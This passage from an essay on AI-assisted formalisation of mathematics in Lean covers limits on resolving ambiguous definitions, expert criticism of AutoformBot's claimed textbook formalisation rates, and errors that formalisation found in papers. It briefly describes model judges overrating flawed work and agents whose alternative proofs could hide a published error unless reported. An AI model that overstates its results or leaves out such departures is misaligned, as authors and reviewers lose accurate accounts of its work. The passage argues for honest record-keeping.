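For any particular n, the oracle could determine whether the equation has a solution, because one can write a program that tries all possibilities and stops if it finds one. To find s, one would ask about n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. This search eventually finds s if it exists, but otherwise goes on forever. The oracle can't determine whether the search will stop, because it only works on ordinary programs and this search uses the oracle itself. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for all polynomials either.

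One could imagine a second oracle for programs that use the first, a third for programs that use the second, and so on. No oracle in this sequence can always settle the existence question for definitions with long enough chains of "for every" and "there is". The claim that resolving ambiguity is "harder than any computational problem" means precisely that it is harder than every problem at any fixed level of this hierarchy.

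### What the limit means for an ordinary paper

The theorem covers translators that must always either give a faithful translation or report that none is possible. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that asks the author. An agent could also avoid deciding whether s exists by adding "s exists" as a hypothesis and pointing this out in its report, or by stating it as a lemma with `sorry` as the proof.

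The theorem also concerns infinitely many definitions, whereas a paper has only a few. An author who writes "the smallest n such that" should be able to prove that such an n exists. If the paper contains no such proof and no expert can supply one, the paper has a gap, and formalising the paper is a good way to find it. Similarly, people can prove that particular programs stop even though no method works for every program. Human referees can't decide all of these existence questions either, but refereeing is still useful.

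Calling the textbook example ambiguous is also a stretch, because the definition of s has only one meaning, though it is unclear whether anything satisfies it. Brett Saiki's incomplete definition of rounding to odd is closer to ordinary ambiguity, and he could complete it once he noticed the problem. A careful reader can settle other cases from the context, such as the matrix exercise that GPT-5.2's agent mistranslated.

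Most mistakes in this report are of that kind, and so is the more worrying evidence in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions to the 26 textbooks that Meta formalised with AutoformBot. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the statements as formalised, which matches the figure for *Geometry of Manifolds*. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true share at 0%. Brian Nugent wrote that in algebraic geometry the system had proved "exactly the things that are in Mathlib" and had failed on everything else.

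If McCarthy and Nugent are right, AutoformBot's model judges rated the work on these two subjects far too highly. Their comments aren't an audit of all 26 books, and experts who read the combinatorics formalisation considered most of it solid. But McCarthy and Nugent spotted the problems by knowing the mathematics and reading the code, so better models and more expert reviewers could greatly reduce such errors without contradicting any theorem.

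### How formalisation finds errors in papers

Formalisation can test a written proof if people try to follow it and report what happens. In December 2020, Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment to find out whether a proof was correct. A large group of volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished the formalisation in July 2022. Lee cites it as a project whose actual goal was to validate the proof. Hales's formalisation of the Kepler conjecture had a similar purpose, because the original proof depended on computer calculations that reviewers found hard to verify.

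A formal proof that keeps the structure of the paper can also show where a theorem could be improved. Terence Tao's project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture formalised a bound of 2K¹². A mathematician named Liao later lowered the exponent to 11 by changing a constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. Updating the formal proof seems to have been fairly easy. Lean could flag any step that failed with the new constant.

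Several of the AI projects found mistakes. Theo's agents discovered the gap in Pham's published proof, and Axiom reported mostly minor errors in published arguments for the classification of finite simple groups. The team that formalised statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* found missing assumptions in several papers.

We know about these errors because someone reported them. An agent that finds a different proof of the same result can leave less evidence of an error in the published one. The gap in Pham's proof appears in the axiom list only because Theo's agents had no other proof of the inequality. If they had found one, the list would have contained only the standard axioms, and unless the agents had also reported the false lemma, readers could have taken the list as confirmation of the published argument.

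For readers to learn of such errors, an agent has to keep a record as it works. For each numbered definition, lemma and theorem in the paper, it should note the name of the formal counterpart, if there is one, and whether that version is equivalent, weaker, stronger or simply different. Where the formal proof departs from the written one, the agent should also give the reason:

- *The written step is false.* The record should contain a counterexample, if possible one that Lean has checked.
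- *The agent couldn't make the written step work.* The step may be wrong, or the agent may have missed something, so an expert should look at it first.
- *Another argument was easier.* The written step may be fine, but Lean hasn't checked it.

For the wrong factorisation, the counterexample takes a few lines:

```
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
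  norm_num at h0
```

Here `h0` is the claimed equation at x = 0, and `norm_num` reduces it to a contradiction. An author who sees this doesn't have to trust the agent's opinion that the proof is wrong.

For the first Navier–Stokes mismatch, a short note would have been enough:

The closest formal result to Lemma 8.6 is `norm_derivativeWord_inverse_le`, which requires m + 5 derivatives of F, while the paper requires m + 4. The weaker bound is sufficient for the formal proof of the main theorem, but the code does not prove the bound in the paper.

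Agents should write such notes when they change a step. By the end of a long run, the failed attempts may no longer be in their context, and the finished code contains only the argument that worked. A separate reviewer can then compare the notes with the paper and the code.
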